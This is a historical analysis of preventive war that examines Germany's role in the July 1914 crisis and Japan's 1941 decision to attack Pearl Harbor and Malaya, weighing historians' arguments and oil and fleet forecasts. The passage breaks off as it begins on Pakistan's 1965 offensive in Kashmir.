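On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb student shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, at Sarajevo. Austria's leaders wanted to crush Serbia but would not act without German support, because Russia might come to Serbia's defence. On 5 July the Kaiser told the Austrian ambassador that Germany would stand by Austria even if Russia intervened, and Bethmann confirmed this the next day. According to a diary entry on the Kaiser's meeting with his advisers on 5 July, the general view was that Russia would stay out if Austria moved quickly.

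Austria waited almost four weeks after the murder before delivering its ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July, in terms that it expected Serbia to reject. Serbia accepted most of them two days later. By then the Tsar had approved measures for the "period preparatory to war", a stage short of mobilisation that Russia had created in 1913. When the Kaiser read the Serbian reply on 28 July, he thought it removed every reason for war, and he proposed that Austria occupy Belgrade as a guarantee and then negotiate. Austria declared war on Serbia the same day, and Bethmann passed on the Kaiser's proposal late and in a weakened form.

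Moltke next sent Bethmann a memorandum, published as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (1914). It reached the chancellor on 29 July, the day Russia announced a partial mobilisation against Austria. Moltke argued that war was now close to certain. With Russia mobilised on its border, Austria could not attack Serbia without mobilising its whole army, and that would make a clash with Russia inevitable. Germany would then have to mobilise to save its ally, and France would join Russia. He added that Germany's position worsened each day that Russia and France prepared unchecked.

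In May 1914 Moltke was worried about the next two or three years, but by late July he was worried about the next few days. His first motive was preventive, and the second was close to preemptive because he thought the enemy was already getting ready to fight. Both worries concerned the Schlieffen Plan, which depended on Germany mobilizing a few weeks faster than Russia. The Great Programme would remove that lead by 1917, and secret Russian preparations might remove it by the following week.

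On the evening of 29 July Bethmann learned that Britain would probably not stay neutral if France were involved. Early on 30 July he telegraphed Vienna, urging it to halt its army in Belgrade and accept mediation, and saying that Germany refused to be dragged into a world war if Vienna ignored its advice. But the same day Moltke urged Vienna to mobilise against Russia at once, and the Austrian foreign minister is said to have asked who was in charge in Berlin.

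That afternoon the Tsar ordered general mobilisation, which included the armies facing Germany. The news reached Berlin around noon on 31 July. Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising, received no satisfactory answer, and on 1 August mobilised and declared war. That evening a telegram from Lichnowsky suggested that Britain might keep France out. The Kaiser wanted to send the whole army east. Moltke told him that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and the western plan went ahead.

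Germany's war plan did not allow a pause after mobilisation. German troops had to capture the Belgian fortress of Liège within days, before Belgium could strengthen it, or the armies behind them would jam up. On 2 August Germany demanded free passage through Belgium. Belgium refused, and Germany invaded on 4 August. Austria had fired first, on Serbia, but Germany initiated the wider war because it was the first to use large-scale force against another great power and its allies.

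### Did Berlin want the war?

Fritz Fischer argued in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961) and its successor that Germany had been reaching for world power since the 1890s, that its rulers also hoped a victory would silence the socialists at home, and that from early July 1914 they used Sarajevo to start a continental war while they still had a good chance of winning. His follower Imanuel Geiss and, later, John Röhl defended much of this. Annika Mombauer, Moltke's biographer, gives the military the central role, arguing that the general staff had wanted a war for years and influenced civilians who were ready to risk one.

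Trachtenberg disputes Fischer's use of evidence. On 30 July Bethmann told the Prussian ministers that Russia's mobilisation was not comparable with a western one and that Russia did not want war. Fischer cited this as evidence that Germany did not really feel threatened when Russia ordered general mobilisation. But Bethmann was discussing the earlier, partial mobilisation and summarising what the Russian foreign minister had told the German ambassador. Fischer also quoted Admiral Müller's remark that the mood was "brilliant" when Russia mobilised, but gave no weight to Bethmann's statement of 30 July that control had been lost or to a despairing note the Kaiser wrote the same day.

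The domestic part of Fischer's argument has held up least well. In June 1914 Bethmann said that a world war was more likely to strengthen the socialists and might topple several thrones. Raymond Poidevin, who worked through the German archives on economic relations with France, found no document in which business leaders called for war.

Schuker, replying in the same forum, thinks Fischer's readings of the documents are usually convincing and Trachtenberg exaggerates the errors. Copeland goes further than Fischer and thinks Germany preferred a continental war to even a successful local war against Serbia, because 1914 might be its last good chance to fight Russia.

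Levy, who defines preventive war more strictly than most, ranks German leaders' preferences differently. He thinks they most wanted a local war in which Austria defeated Serbia and Russia stood aside. Their second choice was a continental war against Russia and France, their third a negotiated settlement, and their last a war that included Britain. On this view, they did have a preventive motive, which made a continental war tolerable to them, so they took a risk they would probably have refused if they had expected Germany to be stronger in 1917.

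In the early hours of 30 July, after learning that Britain would probably fight, Bethmann changed course and sent telegrams pressing Austria to stop, as Levy's ranking predicts. He had no reason to do this if he wanted a continental war above all, since one was about to begin, and if he had mainly wanted peace, he could have pressed Austria days earlier, when the Kaiser proposed it. Copeland can reply that Bethmann was only arranging for Russia to take the blame. That may be partly true, since Bethmann cared a great deal about who mobilised first, but it doesn't explain why he told Vienna in secret that it must give ground.

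Some historians deny that the preventive motive mattered at all. Thomas Otte writes that Bethmann gave no thought to a preventive war and was trying to keep the conflict local. Hew Strachan thinks that Moltke's ideas on the subject played no role in July. They have a point about the first weeks of the crisis, when Moltke was away at a spa and discussion centered on Serbia. But Jagow cited Russia's future strength to justify the policy in his letter of 18 July. Trachtenberg, though critical of Fischer, also thinks that preventive reasoning clearly shaped German conduct.

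John Vasquez uses a stricter definition in *Was the first world war a preventive war?*. He would call a war preventive only if the preventive motive was the main cause and any others were absent or clearly secondary. By that standard 1914 is doubtful, because Germany was also trying to save its only reliable ally. The two motives were hard to separate, since losing Austria would have widened the power gap just as an expansion of the Russian army would. In November 1912 Bethmann had told a committee of the German states that if Austria had to fight for its position, Germany must stand beside it, so that it would not have to fight alone later with a weakened Austria at its side.

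Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) moved the discussion away from Berlin. Clark takes Austria's grievance against Serbia seriously and describes how decisions in Belgrade, St Petersburg, Paris, Vienna and Berlin combined to produce a war that no single government had planned. Williamson (2014) also reassesses the war's origins in *July 1914 revisited and revised: The erosion of the German paradigm*. He recalls that two days before the invasion of Belgium, a Harvard historian told readers of the New York Times that the real cause was Austria's fear of a Serbian empire.

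The preventive motive still influenced Germany's decision even if other governments share responsibility for the war, but it was not enough on its own. German leaders had considered preventive war since at least 1912 without starting one. The motive led to war only when combined with the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Austria-Hungary's determination to punish Serbia and Russia's determination to prevent it.

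### Everyone's favoured year

Snyder found that Russia and France also thought 1914 was a good time to fight, though they should have wanted to wait if Germany's relative power was declining. He attributes this to alliance worries and domestic politics, which led each government to judge its prospects in its own way.

On 30 July General Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, wrote that there would never be a better occasion from a strategic point of view. The reason was political. France could be sure that Russia would fight in a quarrel over Serbia, but Russia might hang back if the dispute was only between France and Germany. Bethmann reasoned in almost the same way about Austria, according to Riezler's diary. A war that began in the Balkans guaranteed France and Germany the help of their allies, and neither could count on such a quarrel arising again.

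Both sides could therefore prefer war in 1914 even if both were right about the trend in the armies. Snyder takes this as a limit on bargaining theory. A defender of the theory could answer that each side was comparing its chances with and without its ally, and wrongly assumed that the ally would desert it later.

In an exchange of letters, Snyder and Levy (2015), *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?*, Levy doubts that Russia's leaders thought 1914 was a good year for war, since their army was growing. Much of the evidence supports him. An entry in 1914-1918-Online notes that the Russian high command knew the time was not right, because the Great Programme would not produce results for several years. War Minister Sukhomlinov sounded confident in official meetings during the crisis, but tried through informal channels to let the foreign minister know how weak the army was. Even Castelnau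 privately thought that France would be technically better prepared in another year.

Preferring war now to war later is also different from wanting war at all. Copeland argues that France and Russia preferred the status quo, or failing that a negotiated settlement, and mobilised because they believed Germany was about to fight. Schuker adds that preventive ideas in those two countries were mostly confined to soldiers, who had less influence than soldiers in Berlin. Trachtenberg's best reply is a diary entry of 6 August in which President Poincaré wrote that the worst thing that could happen was for Germany to accept American mediation, because Germany would remain as strong as ever and France would soon face new threats. But the war had begun by then, so the entry is poor evidence of what he wanted in July.

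If Levy is right about Russia, its conduct is puzzling, because a state that will be stronger in three years has good reason to give way now. Russia had given way in 1909, when it accepted Austria's annexation of Bosnia, but it stood firm in 1914. Its ministers feared that another retreat would cost them their standing in the Balkans and at home, where the press and the educated public were demanding support for Serbia. Germany had made a bargain less likely by promising Austria its backing before anyone had discussed terms. Neither side proposed anything that would have dealt with Germany's real worry, such as a limit on the Great Programme in return for restraint in the west, and any such promise would have faced the commitment problem.

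Moltke's expectations are also hard to reconcile with any account of the war as a calculated act. In Powell's model, no fall in a state's chances can justify a war that destroys half of what is at stake. Moltke told Bethmann that this war would ruin the civilisation of almost all Europe for decades. As early as 1905 he had predicted that a war with France alone would be long and exhausting even if Germany won, and the general staff had concluded in prewar studies that Germany could not surround and destroy the French army as the plan required. The historian Stig Förster finds it hard to understand how men who believed this could press for war without preparing for a long one.

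Moltke may have thought the destruction of a war would come anyway. He had called war inevitable in 1912, and if it was, the destruction was no reason to wait. He consistently favored fighting soon. His case for war in 1914 therefore depended on his belief that peace could not last, for which he offered little evidence. Schuker points out that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army.

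### How the gap would have changed by 1917

The military gap would almost certainly have widened. If Russia's Great Programme had run to schedule and Germany had done nothing, the combined peacetime armies of Russia, France and Britain would have grown from about 2.0 to about 2.4 times the size of Germany's and Austria-Hungary's. Russian troops would also have reached the frontier sooner. Moltke was probably right that the Schlieffen Plan would have become unusable.

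Some things would have slowed the shift in power. Russia had taken more than half a year to get its programme through the ministries, and its railways were a weak point. Cvetkovski (2014), in *Railways (Russian Empire)*, lists sparse population, erratic state policy and underdeveloped industry among the reasons they lagged. The general staff's railway plan of 1913 failed because of outside circumstances, chiefly the war, so nobody can say how much of it Russia would have finished by 1917. France's three-year service law was unpopular, and the parties that had opposed it gained seats in the 1914 election. Germany called up only about half of its young men each year, while France called up more than four fifths. Germany could have responded with a larger army and more railways, although its politicians had been reluctant to pay for them.

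The economic gap would hardly have changed in three years. Germany was still gaining on Britain and France, and Russia's economy was growing at about the same pace as Germany's. A longer peace might have helped Germany, which was one reason Jagow gave for refusing Moltke in the spring.

The larger error was to assume that if Germany could not win a war on two fronts, it could not survive one either. Moltke feared that Germany would become unable to win such a war, but in 1914 defenders with modern rifles, machine guns and artillery had the advantage. Russia invaded East Prussia in mid-August, before its mobilisation was complete and sooner than the Germans had expected. According to Sergeev, 26 Russian divisions faced 16 German ones, and the Germans won. The same defensive advantage worked against Germany in the west, where its great offensive, launched at what Moltke considered the last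 good moment, failed on the Marne in September.

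## Japan's attack on the United States and Britain in 1941

In the early hours of 8 December 1941, Tokyo time, Japanese troops landed in British Malaya, and about an hour later Japanese aircraft bombed the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. Japan was already fighting a large war in China. Now it was also at war with the British Empire and with the United States, which had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity and whose factories Japan could not reach. Japan's leaders knew that their own planners put American war potential at seven or eight times Japan's, and nobody proposed to invade the United States. They attacked because they expected Japan to be unable to fight at all within two years, and because the Americans were asking Japan to give up most of what it had conquered since 1937.

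### China and the southern colonies

Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. By 1941 it held most of the Chinese coast, but Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government fought on from the interior with American and British supplies. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, puts the Japanese army's dead in China at 180,000. The war also made Japan more dependent on imports from the United States, which opposed the war. The United States supplied 80 percent of Japan's oil in the 1930s, according to Lehmann (2009), and American firms also sold Japan scrap iron, copper and machine tools.

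Germany's victories in 1940 seemed to give Japan a chance to obtain the oil, rubber and tin it lacked. France and the Netherlands had fallen and Britain was fighting for survival, and the three countries' colonies in Southeast Asia had these resources. In September 1940 Japan moved troops into northern French Indochina and signed the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy. It hoped that the risk of a war on two oceans would keep the United States out of Asia. But the pact convinced American leaders that Japan was Hitler's partner. President Franklin Roosevelt's government had already restricted exports of aviation fuel, and it now cut off exports of scrap iron to Japan, then steel and copper.

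### The fleet ratio

The Japanese navy had long believed that it needed about 70 percent of American tonnage to win a defensive battle in the western Pacific, because an American fleet would lose strength as it crossed the ocean. It had that much in 1941. But in July 1940, after the fall of France, the US Congress had passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorised a 70 percent increase in the US navy's tonnage, including 18 aircraft carriers, 115 destroyers and 43 submarines. Record gives the Japanese navy's forecasts, based on the two countries' building programmes and excluding war losses.

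| Year | Japanese tonnage as a share of American |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% |
| 1942 | 65% |
| 1943 | 50% |
| 1944 | 30% |

For the moment Japan was better placed than the first row suggests, because the United States kept much of its fleet in the Atlantic. Admiral Nagano Osami, chief of the naval general staff, told a conference on 5 November 1941 that the overall ratio of Japanese to American naval strength was 7.5 to 10. He said 60 percent of the American ships were in the Pacific, which gave Japan an advantage there of 7.5 to 6. Japan also had ten aircraft carriers in that ocean to America's three. But Japan had only a tenth of America's industry, and its admirals could work out roughly when their local superiority would end.

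Nagano was already thinking this way before the Americans cut off Japan's oil. The records of the decisive meetings, translated by Nobutaka Ike in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967), show him telling ministers on 21 July that Japan now had a chance of beating the United States, but that winning would be difficult by the second half of 1942 and Japan's position would keep getting worse after that.

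However, the fleet forecasts alone had not moved Japan towards war. By March 1941, eight months after the Two-Ocean Navy Act, the naval staff had made only an extremely rough study of total war against the United States and Britain, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a history that former Japanese officers compiled for the American occupation.

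### Oil

Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil. In mid-1941 its stocks would cover 18 to 24 months of normal use, according to Record, and less if it fought a major campaign. Those stocks totaled about 8.4 million tons, which implies normal use of roughly 350,000 to 470,000 tons a month.

In late July Japan sent troops into southern Indochina, within reach of Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, and the British and Dutch governments did the same. Roosevelt wanted Japan to apply for a licence for each purchase, so that he could tighten the noose "now and then" without cutting off all trade. He had warned colleagues that stopping the oil completely would push Japan into attacking the Indies. But officials in the State and Treasury departments, led by Dean Acheson, refused every application. Roosevelt learned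 of this in August and let it stand. Historians still debate why. The three governments' measures cut off between half and three quarters of Japan's foreign trade.

The freeze surprised Tokyo. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, another history by former Japanese officers, reports that the government and the high command had thought an economic break no more than 50 percent likely. Nagano told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war and that he doubted Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time. Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, an essay for the US Army's official history, adds that Nagano at this point advised dropping the Tripartite Pact and coming to terms with the Americans.

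By October he was the one pressing for speed, telling a meeting that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour, or about 290,000 tons a month. On 30 October Suzuki Teiichi, president of the Planning Board, which managed the war economy, set out what would happen if Japan went to war in early December and captured the southern oilfields within four or five months.

| Year of war | New oil supply (million tons) | Stock left at the end of the year (million tons) |
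|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.60 | 0.15 |
| Third | 5.30 | 0.70 |

On these figures, Japan would use about 5 million tons of oil in the second year and end it with enough for eleven days. Suzuki also calculated that if Japan waited until March 1942, it would run short of oil by the middle of the second year of war and be unable to go on fighting. A four-month delay would therefore make a war that was just possible on paper impossible. Even without the delay, the margin was so thin that a small error in any of his assumptions could have eliminated it.

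### From July to December

Ministers and the two chiefs of staff settled policy at liaison conferences. They then presented important decisions at an imperial conference, where the Emperor listened, usually in silence, and approved them.

The first imperial conference that led towards war met on 2 July 1941, ten days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Foreign Minister Matsuoka Yosuke and Hara Yoshimichi, president of the Privy Council, wanted to attack the Soviet Union while it was weak. The others preferred to move south. The conference approved the occupation of southern Indochina and resolved not to be deterred by the possibility of war with Britain and the United States. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* plays down this resolution and argues that it was not a decision to fight. The participants probably did not intend it as one, but they had accepted a serious risk of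 war before the Americans cut off the oil.

The freeze had been in force for six weeks when the conference met on 6 September. Suzuki said Japan's liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942, even with strict controls on civilian use. Nagano and General Sugiyama Hajime, the army chief of staff, conceded that a war would probably be long but said Japan's position was getting worse. Nagano compared the country to a gravely ill patient who would decline slowly without a dangerous operation but might survive with it. The conference agreed to complete preparations for war while continuing to negotiate, and to decide on war if the talks showed no prospect of success by early October. The Emperor broke with custom and read aloud a poem by his grandfather that lamented strife among nations.

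The chiefs of staff then pressed for a time limit on diplomacy, asking on 24 September for a decision by 15 October. They wanted to start the southern campaign by mid-November and finish most of it by mid-March, before any Soviet attack in the north. The prime minister, Prince Konoe Fumimaro, wanted more time and was ready to promise a withdrawal from China, but General Tojo Hideki, the war minister, refused. According to JACAR, Foreign Minister Toyoda argued at a meeting on 12 October that there was still room for an agreement. The navy minister, Admiral Oikawa, would not commit himself. Konoe resigned on 16 October, and Tojo succeeded him with instructions from the Emperor to review the question afresh.

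The review ended with a meeting on 1 November that ran past midnight. The participants considered whether to avoid war and endure the hardship, go to war at once, or prepare for war while negotiating. In Ike's translation, Finance Minister Kaya asked whether the American fleet would attack if Japan did nothing for three years. Nagano said the chances were even. Kaya said he did not expect the Americans to come, and asked why Japan should fight now. Nagano answered that the time for war "will not come later". The case for attacking depended on what the United States would do with its future strength, and Nagano had little evidence about that.

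Kaya and the new foreign minister, Togo Shigenori, obtained one more month for diplomacy. The imperial conference of 5 November decided to go to war in early December unless the talks succeeded by midnight on 30 November. Tojo said that in two years Japan would have no oil for military use, and feared that it would become a "third-class nation" if it did nothing. Suzuki argued that without war Japan would lose the power to resist and have to yield to the United States.

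On 26 November Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, gave Japan a note asking it to withdraw from China and Indochina and effectively abandon the Tripartite Pact. The carriers bound for Pearl Harbor had already sailed, under orders to turn back if the talks succeeded. The Emperor approved war at a conference on 1 December. Togo told the conference that he thought Hull's "China" included Manchuria, but he was not certain. Hara predicted early victories, warned that a long war would be extremely difficult, and consented because he saw no alternative.

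### Forecasts of defeat

In July and August 1941, the Total War Research Institute, a Japanese government body founded in 1940, simulated a war over the Indies. About thirty-five promising officials, officers and company employees, mostly in their early thirties, played the cabinet. They concluded that Japan would win at first, but would lose merchant ships faster than it could replace them and be defeated in a long war that the Soviet Union would eventually enter. They presented this to Konoe's government at the end of August. By the participants' accounts, Tojo praised their work but said that real war did not follow such calculations, and that in 1904 nobody had been sure of beating Russia either. Inose Naoki's 1983 book reconstructs the exercise from diaries and interviews.

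Morton describes other studies by the same institute that set out a timetable for invading the Indies in November and attacking British and American territory in December. The institute therefore helped plan the war as well as forecasting that Japan would lose it, and the army and navy took up the planning.

A second group worked for the army, where Lieutenant Colonel Akimaru Jirō had recruited leading economists to estimate how long each power could sustain a war. He later recalled telling the army's leaders that Britain and America together had about twenty times Japan's economic strength, and that Japan could fight for about two years on its stocks. One of the economists, Arisawa Hiromi, remembered hearing that Sugiyama found no fault with the reasoning but ordered the copies of the report burned because its conclusion contradicted national policy.

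The economic historian Makino Kuniaki, who published a study of the unit in 2018, doubts the story of suppression, because some of the reports survived and the economists had published similar figures in magazines. He thinks officers already knew about the gap, which would explain why the report made so little difference to them. They could see from a twentyfold disparity that Japan would lose a long war, but also that waiting would not help, because Japan could never close such a gap. Makino also points out that the unit identified shipping as the weak point of the Anglo-American alliance. Readers looking for hope could conclude that Britain might collapse if German submarines sank enough ships.

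### The plan

Japan's first aim was the oil. In August the planners considered invading Malaya and the Indies and leaving the Philippines, then an American possession, for later. The army liked this plan because it might delay American entry into the war. The navy objected that American ships and aircraft in the Philippines could cut the sea route back to Japan, and that the islands might become impregnable if Japan left them alone. The two services agreed to attack Malaya and the Philippines simultaneously. Fear that the United States would grow stronger influenced the choice of targets as well as the date.

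Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who commanded the Combined Fleet, insisted on adding an attack on Pearl Harbor to the war plan. He wanted to disable the American fleet for about six months while Japan conquered the south. His colleagues thought the attack too risky but gave way in October after he threatened to resign. The plan resembled the opening of Japan's war with Russia in 1904, but Yamamoto was much less hopeful than that war's planners had been. He told Konoe that he could "run wild" for six months or a year but had no confidence about the second or third year.

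After the conquests, Japan would fortify a perimeter running from the Kuril Islands through Wake, the Marshalls and the Bismarck Archipelago to Java, Sumatra and Burma. The Americans would have to take it island by island. Under the plan, Germany would meanwhile defeat Britain, and the Americans, alone and tired of casualties, would negotiate. Morton finds no sign in the plans that Japan sought America's total defeat. The planners admitted they could not say how the war would end. In a paper for the September conference, they wrote that an American surrender was almost out of the question, but they could not rule out "a great change in American public opinion".

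The weakest part of Japan's plan was its last step, getting the United States to accept a settlement. Many officers thought of Americans as rich, divided and unwilling to suffer. Rear Admiral Nakazawa Tasuku believed that a nation of immigrants would lose heart after one severe blow. Nobody studied how Pearl Harbor would affect American morale. Russett notes in *No Clear and Present Danger* (1972) that Japan's leaders never seriously considered what would make the United States stop short of crushing them. German support was also uncertain. On 5 November Hara worried that the Americans might offer Hitler peace once Japan attacked them, and the Japanese fleet set out before Tokyo had a signed German promise to join the war. Japan also had no obvious mediator, since the United States, which had brokered its peace with Russia, was now the enemy.

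### Why American deterrence failed

Roosevelt's government tried to hold Japan back by restricting trade, keeping the fleet at Pearl Harbor from the spring of 1940 instead of bringing it home to California, and sending long-range B-17 bombers to the Philippines from the summer of 1941. Acheson recalled that officials saw some danger of provoking Japan but thought "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States.

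Acheson was right that war would be a disaster for Japan, but Brown argued in *Deterrence Failures and Deterrence Strategies* (1977), a RAND Corporation paper, that Japan's leaders were comparing war with the peace they expected. Without war, they thought Japan would run out of oil and then have to take orders from Washington, and they considered that more miserable than war.

The military measures also gave Japan reasons to hurry. Yamamoto observed that Japan could strike a fleet that was close enough to strike Japan. The bombers in the Philippines were too few to stop an invasion in 1941 but might have been a serious obstacle a year later. Record quotes Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, who judged that announcing a deterrent before the forces were in place made an early strike more attractive.

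Record also faults Roosevelt for never saying plainly that he would fight if Japan attacked British or Dutch territory. Roosevelt could not be sure that Congress would support him, and he gave Britain a firm promise only in the first days of December. But a clearer threat would probably have changed little. Russett shows that Japan's army and navy staffs had concluded by the spring of 1941 that attacking the southern colonies meant war with America, and they planned Pearl Harbor for that reason.

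Japan's main error may have been to attack American territory at all, according to the US Army's official history, which Record quotes on HistoryNet. If Japan had taken only the British and Dutch colonies, the United States might have stayed out of the war, or entered it divided and more willing to settle.

### Why they chose war

Russett argues that Japan would not have attacked without the embargo. The sequence of planning supports him, since Japan's army and navy did not agree on a strategy for fighting the Western powers together until mid-August, three weeks after the freeze. The embargo was necessary for war in 1941, but Japan had provoked it by occupying southern Indochina to put pressure on the Indies, and its leaders had accepted the risk of war when they did so.

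The embargo forced a choice on Japan's leaders only because they would not accept the terms for lifting it. Tojo told Konoe that he could not give way on stationing troops in China, and he feared that extremists in the army would revolt if he did. In the 1930s, assassins had killed several politicians who seemed too conciliatory. Even Togo, one of the most moderate ministers, thought that accepting Hull's terms amounted to national suicide. After four years of war in China and so many deaths, no faction was willing to propose a withdrawal that would look like defeat.

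Rivalry between the army and the navy helped silence the doubters. The army saw a war with America as the navy's business and would not object unless the admirals said they could not win. The admirals found that hard to say after two decades of asking for money to fight the United States. Oikawa's silence on 12 October is the clearest example. In *Japan 1941* (2013), the historian Eri Hotta describes leaders who privately expected to lose and waited for someone else to stop the process. Kingston's review of the book, *A High-Stakes Gamble*, highlights Hotta's point that the system left nobody feeling responsible for starting the war. This explains much of what happened in September and October, but less about November, when Tojo's cabinet had dropped the earlier deadline, reviewed every option for ten days and again chosen war.

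Record gives more weight to pride. Nagano said in September that Japan faced ruin either way and would rather go down fighting than surrender. But he and Japan's other leaders also spent months calculating tonnage and fuel, which they would have had little reason to do if honour were the whole explanation. Honour seems to have mattered mainly because it made concessions harder for them to accept.

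None of these motives was new in 1941. The army had refused to leave China for years, and the services had always been rivals. The oil and fleet forecasts explain the timing better. Noguchi (2007) makes the strongest claim in *Theory of Power Shifts and the Pacific War*, arguing that only a theory of power shifts can account for the timing. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in a 1988 article that the decision was rational given what Japan's leaders valued, and that they reached it after a long and painful debate between two repugnant alternatives. Monteiro and Debs cite him for the same preventive logic in *An Economic Theory of War* (2018).

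The staffs described the commitment problem almost word for word in their papers for the conference of 6 September. They wrote that even if Japan made concessions for a temporary peace, the United States was "sure to demand more and more concessions" once it was stronger. An American promise to restore the oil would not have solved this problem, since Washington could cut it off again when the new fleet was ready.

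The war is hard to justify under Powell's bargaining model. If Japan had a 30 percent chance of success in 1941 and none by 1944, fighting would make sense for a very patient state only if war destroyed less than about 23 percent of what was at stake. Yamamoto expected Tokyo to burn to the ground three times. The decision fits the model only if Japan's leaders thought peace would destroy as much as war, and many of them said so. They treated withdrawal from China as ruin, although it would have left the home islands, Korea and Taiwan untouched.

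Makino explains this with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In one of their experiments, people chose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses more on average (3,200), but 92 percent took it. When the same sums were gains, 80 percent preferred the certain 3,000. People judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, take risks to avoid a loss, and give small probabilities too much weight.

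Makino sees Japan's leaders as choosing between peace, in which Japan would almost certainly decline within two or three years, and war, which would very probably end in a crushing defeat. War also offered a small chance that Germany would win, Britain would fall and the Americans would settle. They chose war even though it was worse on average. Makino adds that groups often make more extreme decisions than their members would alone. Tojo reportedly told Konoe that a man must sometimes jump with his eyes shut from the veranda of Kiyomizu, a Kyoto temple built on a steep hillside.

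Prospect theory accounts for the willingness to gamble, but the explanation depends on where the leaders set their reference point. A government that took Japan's borders of 1936 as normal would have seen withdrawal from China as the end of a costly adventure. Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, tries to address this problem by applying the theory to the Imperial Army instead of Japan as a whole, and by starting from the desires and emotions that shaped how the army saw its options. Kobayashi thinks the decision makes no sense if we assume a rational Japan, whereas Sagan thinks it does. The evidence can't easily separate the two views, because a rational leader who believed that peace meant ruin would also have gambled. Kaya's exchange with Nagano slightly favours Makino, because Kaya offered his colleagues a milder future and they barely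 discussed it.

### Could a different American offer have avoided war?

The limited embargo that Roosevelt wanted would have been the easiest way to avoid war in 1941. Japan could not have built up its oil stocks, but it would not have faced running out either. The fleet ratio would still have worried Nagano, and Japan might have pushed further south anyway. But it would have had less reason to move before winter, when German victory began to look doubtful.

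Konoe proposed a personal meeting with Roosevelt in August. The Americans insisted on settling the main issues first, including China. Tojo had agreed to the meeting only if Konoe used it to press the existing programme, so it is hard to see what Konoe could have offered.

In November Tokyo sent two proposals that came closer to an agreement. Plan A dealt with China and would have kept Japanese troops in parts of the north, Inner Mongolia and Hainan for a period Japan thought of as about 25 years. Hull rejected it. Plan B was a truce. Japan would advance no further and would move its troops from southern to northern Indochina, and the United States would restore trade, supply oil and do nothing to hinder peace between Japan and China, which in practice meant ending aid to Chiang. Hull's staff drafted a counter-offer of a three-month truce, with a limited supply of oil for Japanese civilian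 use in return for the withdrawal from southern Indochina. Chiang protested bitterly and Churchill supported him. Hull dropped the draft and sent the note of 26 November.

Several historians regard this as the last missed chance. John Toland blamed Washington for making China, which was not vital to its interests, the centre of its policy at the last moment, and wrote that the war "need not have been fought". Domestic obstacles were considerable, since the share of Americans who wanted to check Japan even at the risk of war had risen from 57 percent in July to 70 percent in September. Even so, a truce until March 1942 might well have prevented the attack. By then the season for the southern campaign would have passed, and the Soviet army had begun to drive the Germans back from Moscow on 5 December 1941, two days before Pearl Harbor.

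The same facts explain why Tokyo might have refused a truce. The American army and navy chiefs wanted one because it would give them time to strengthen the Philippines, which the Japanese staffs feared. On Suzuki's figures, a small supply of oil for civilian use would not have restored Japan's ability to fight after March. To make waiting safe for Japan, the Americans would have had to supply large amounts of oil and stop reinforcing the Philippines while Japan was still fighting in China. Roosevelt could not have promised that for long. A truce would probably have prevented war only if leaders in Tokyo had been willing to let their chance to fight pass.

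### How the forecasts compared with events

The staffs had forecast the opening campaign well. Sugiyama had allowed 100 days to take Malaya and 150 to take the Indies, and they fell in about 70 and 90. The Philippines held out until May 1942, about three times as long as he had expected. Yamamoto's forecast of half a year of victories was almost exact. He lost four carriers at the Battle of Midway in June 1942, six months after Pearl Harbor.

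The fleet forecast was roughly right about the trend but too favorable to Japan, because it left out losses. When the two carrier fleets met in the Philippine Sea in June 1944, Japan had nine carriers, while the United States had fifteen and about twice as many aircraft. Japan's carrier force never recovered from the battle.

The oilfields came back into production faster than Suzuki had assumed, and tankers brought home about 1.5 million tons of oil from the south in 1942, five times his forecast. But Japan used about 8 million tons that year, against the 5 million or so in the plan. Suzuki had expected 4.5 million tons from the south in 1944, but only about 1 million arrived because American submarines and aircraft were sinking the tankers. The planners had assumed that Japan would lose 800,000 to 1 million tons of merchant shipping a year. It lost about that much in 1942, nearly twice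 as much in 1943 and almost four times as much in 1944. The students at the Total War Research Institute had been right that shipping losses would lead to Japan's defeat.

Japan's political assumptions failed first. Pearl Harbor ended the American debate about staying out of the war, and Britain did not fall. The Americans accepted the losses needed to break Japan's defensive perimeter and demanded unconditional surrender. The Soviet Union joined the war against Japan in August 1945, as the students had also predicted. Japan lost about three million people between 1937 and 1945. It had to give up Manchuria, Korea and Taiwan, as well as the Chinese territory that Tojo had refused to leave, and it spent nearly seven years under foreign occupation.

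## Pakistan's attack in Kashmir in 1965

On 5 August 1965 Pakistan began sending armed men in civilian dress across the ceasefire line into Indian-held Kashmir, hoping to start a revolt, but none came. On 1 September the Pakistani army attacked with tanks, and on 6 September India invaded Pakistan itself. The two sides stopped fighting seventeen days later, with Kashmir still divided. According to *The Pakistani offensive in Kashmir, 1965* (Paul 1994), India had about five times Pakistan's overall military and industrial strength. Pakistan's president, Field Marshal Ayub Khan, was known for caution, but he approved the plan after his foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, argued that Kashmir would soon be out of reach.

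The dispute dated from 1947, when Britain divided its Indian empire into mostly Hindu India and mostly Muslim Pakistan. Kashmir had a Muslim majority and a Hindu ruler, who made it part of India after fighters from Pakistan invaded. The two countries fought until the end of 1948, and India kept about two thirds of the territory, including the populous Kashmir Valley.

### Fewer men, better weapons

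The figures for men and divisions below are Paul's. The tank and aircraft totals are approximate.

| 1965 | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the armed forces | 870,000 | 230,000 |
| Army divisions | 16 | 8 |
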